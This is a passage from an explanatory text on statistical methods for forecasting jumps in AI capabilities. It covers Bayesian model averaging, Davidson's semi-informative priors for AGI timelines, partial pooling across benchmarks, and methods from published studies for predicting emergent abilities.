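The first model has a Beta(1, 9) prior on the rate of jumps, with a mean of 1 in 10. The second has a Beta(1, 99) prior, with a mean of 1 in 100. With equal prior weights on the two models, the combined chance of a jump is 5.5% before observing any data.

The 20 quiet releases had a probability of 9/29, or 31%, under the first model and 99/119, or 83%, under the second. Bayes' rule therefore lowers the first model's weight from 50% to 27%. Each model's own forecast falls as well, from 10% to 3.3% in the first and from 1% to 0.83% in the second. The combined chance is

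0.27 × 3.3% + 0.73 × 0.83% = 1.5%

Other prior weights give quite different results from the same data.

| Prior weight on the first model | Weight after 20 quiet releases | Chance of a jump at the next release | Chance of at least one in the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 2.8% | 22% |
| 50% | 27% | 1.5% | 13% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.9% | 8% |

A planner who looks ten releases ahead and has a 10% threshold would act in the first two cases but not the third. More data would eventually settle this. After 100 quiet releases, the chances of a jump at the next release in the first two rows would be 0.7% and 0.6%. But leading systems have recently set about four records a year, so the other 80 releases would take nearly 20 years.

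This approach comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), in which Tom Davidson asked how probable artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be to someone who knew little more than that researchers had tried to build it since 1956 without success. The classic answer to such questions is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next attempt after n failures. Its Beta(1, 1) prior would have implied a 50% chance of success in the first year of trying.

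Davidson replaced that starting value with one based on rough comparisons, such as how often other ambitious research projects succeed. The prior is "semi-informative" because it uses these comparisons but ignores detailed evidence about AI. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300 and there has been no success by 2020, the beta formulas give about a 4% chance of success by 2036. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 9%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%.

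Davidson also tried measuring attempts to build AGI by research effort or computing power instead of years. He then averaged over several versions of the model and updated their weights on the failure to build AGI so far, which is a form of Bayesian model averaging. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. That figure is now of historical interest because it deliberately excluded the kind of benchmark evidence that has since accumulated. The method is still useful for forecasting an event that has never happened.

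The forecast's main weakness is that it assumes jumps occur at a constant rate. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, as METR believes they are at Anthropic, jumps may be more likely now than during most of the 20 releases without one, and the forecast would then be too low.

### A table instead of one figure

The example also assumes that the 20 releases are independent and that everyone agrees none was a jump. But the releases may provide only as much information as about seven independent ones, and people could disagree about o1, which was far above one reasonable trend line but ordinary compared with another. The table shows how relaxing these assumptions changes the chance of a jump at the next release.

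| Prior weight on the first model | 20 independent releases, no jump | Worth 7 independent releases, no jump | 20 independent releases, one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The highest figure in the table is about seven times the lowest. Reclassifying a single release triples the forecast in the middle row, so the forecaster should check the definition of a jump before refining anything else. Two of the nine figures exceed a 5% alarm threshold, and both combine a strong prior belief in frequent jumps with a less reassuring reading of the record.

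Sensitivity tables are even more useful for long-range forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder. METR notes that changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. Readers given only a median date could not see how much that date depends on a barely measured parameter.

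### Borrowing information from other benchmarks

A new benchmark may have scores for only three or four leading systems. The forecaster could fit a trend to those alone, which would be very noisy, or assume that the benchmark follows the same trend as all the others. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between the two:

pooled slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the benchmark's own slope, and τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes across benchmarks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores rise by 10 points a year on average and that τ is 3. Scores on a new benchmark rise by 22 points a year, with a standard error of 6. The benchmark's own slope gets a weight of 0.2, and the pooled estimate is 12.4. If more releases cut the standard error to 1.5 and the slope stays at 22, the weight rises to 0.8 and the estimate to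 19.6.

A handful of benchmarks can't determine τ precisely, so the prior matters here as well. If τ were 6, the first estimate would be 16 instead of 12.4.

When METR tested success curves, its predictions kept improving the more it pulled each system's steepness towards the average. They were best with complete pooling, where all systems share a single steepness. This suggests that separate estimates added more noise than information.

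Growth rates are better candidates for pooling across areas than levels, so a forecaster could pool only the doubling times and let each area have its own level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, though often with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons in software and visual computer use both double every seven months, computer use is about three to four years behind.

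However, pooling can hide the jumps that a warning system is meant to catch. If one benchmark rises by 22 points a year while others rise by 10, the difference may be noise, or it may be the first sign of a jump in one ability. Pooling lowers the estimate for that benchmark to 12.4, which assumes the difference is mostly noise. Publishing the benchmark's own slope next to the pooled one would let readers see the possible warning, and using a distribution of slopes with heavier tails would move an outlier less toward the average.

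### Abilities that no AI system has yet shown

If every AI system scores no better than chance on a task, there is no trend to extend, and Ruan and colleagues' method can't help either. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to get around this by training small AI systems further on examples of the task (fine-tuning). They found that the ability then appeared in weaker systems than it otherwise would.

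They measured a system's strength by its *pretraining loss*, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They described the ability with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the starting accuracy, A sets how quickly accuracy rises, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. The more fine-tuning examples a system sees, the earlier that point comes. Snell and colleagues modelled the shift as

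E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples. They fitted both equations together and then reduced D to the handful of examples that a user would put in an ordinary prompt. This gives a forecast of when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. The fit is Bayesian, so it also gives a probability distribution for that point.

The tests used partly trained and finished versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of open systems with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They covered four benchmarks, including school mathematics problems and general knowledge questions. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four. In some cases, the method predicted the ability from systems trained with a quarter of the computing power needed for it to appear. Assuming training compute grows fourfold a year, that would give about one year's warning.

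The evidence is limited because larger open systems had already shown all four abilities, so the researchers knew these abilities could appear at a larger scale. For an ability that has never appeared, the forecaster also has to consider that it may not appear at any realistic scale.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain part of why such forecasts are difficult. For five families of AI systems and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On one science benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer among all possible text, but only 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the probability among the listed options. Marking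 each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a system gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small system gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the only wrong option 1%, while a larger system gives them 4% and 5%. The right answer has become twice as probable, but the larger system gets the question wrong. Switching to the Brier score doesn't solve this, because it also depends on the wrong options.

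Both studies date from a time when forecasters mostly tried to predict the effects of larger training runs. Since then, much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining, so pretraining loss doesn't measure its effects. Developers also keep the weights of most leading systems private, so outsiders can't run Snell and colleagues' full procedure on them. Multiple-choice tests matter less than they did, but METR's tasks have a similar drawback. They are graded pass or fail, so a model gets no credit for nearly finishing a long task.

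The abilities at issue have also changed, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that those relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. AI systems have yet to design an evaluation that METR's staff find useful, and Newsroom America reports that they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Fine-tuning a small system to design evaluations would take many good examples and a reliable way to mark the results, and METR had to rely on its researchers' judgement to mark them. For abilities like these, forecasters still have little beyond experts' warning signs and a prior like the ones in the jump example, with the result shown for several starting values.
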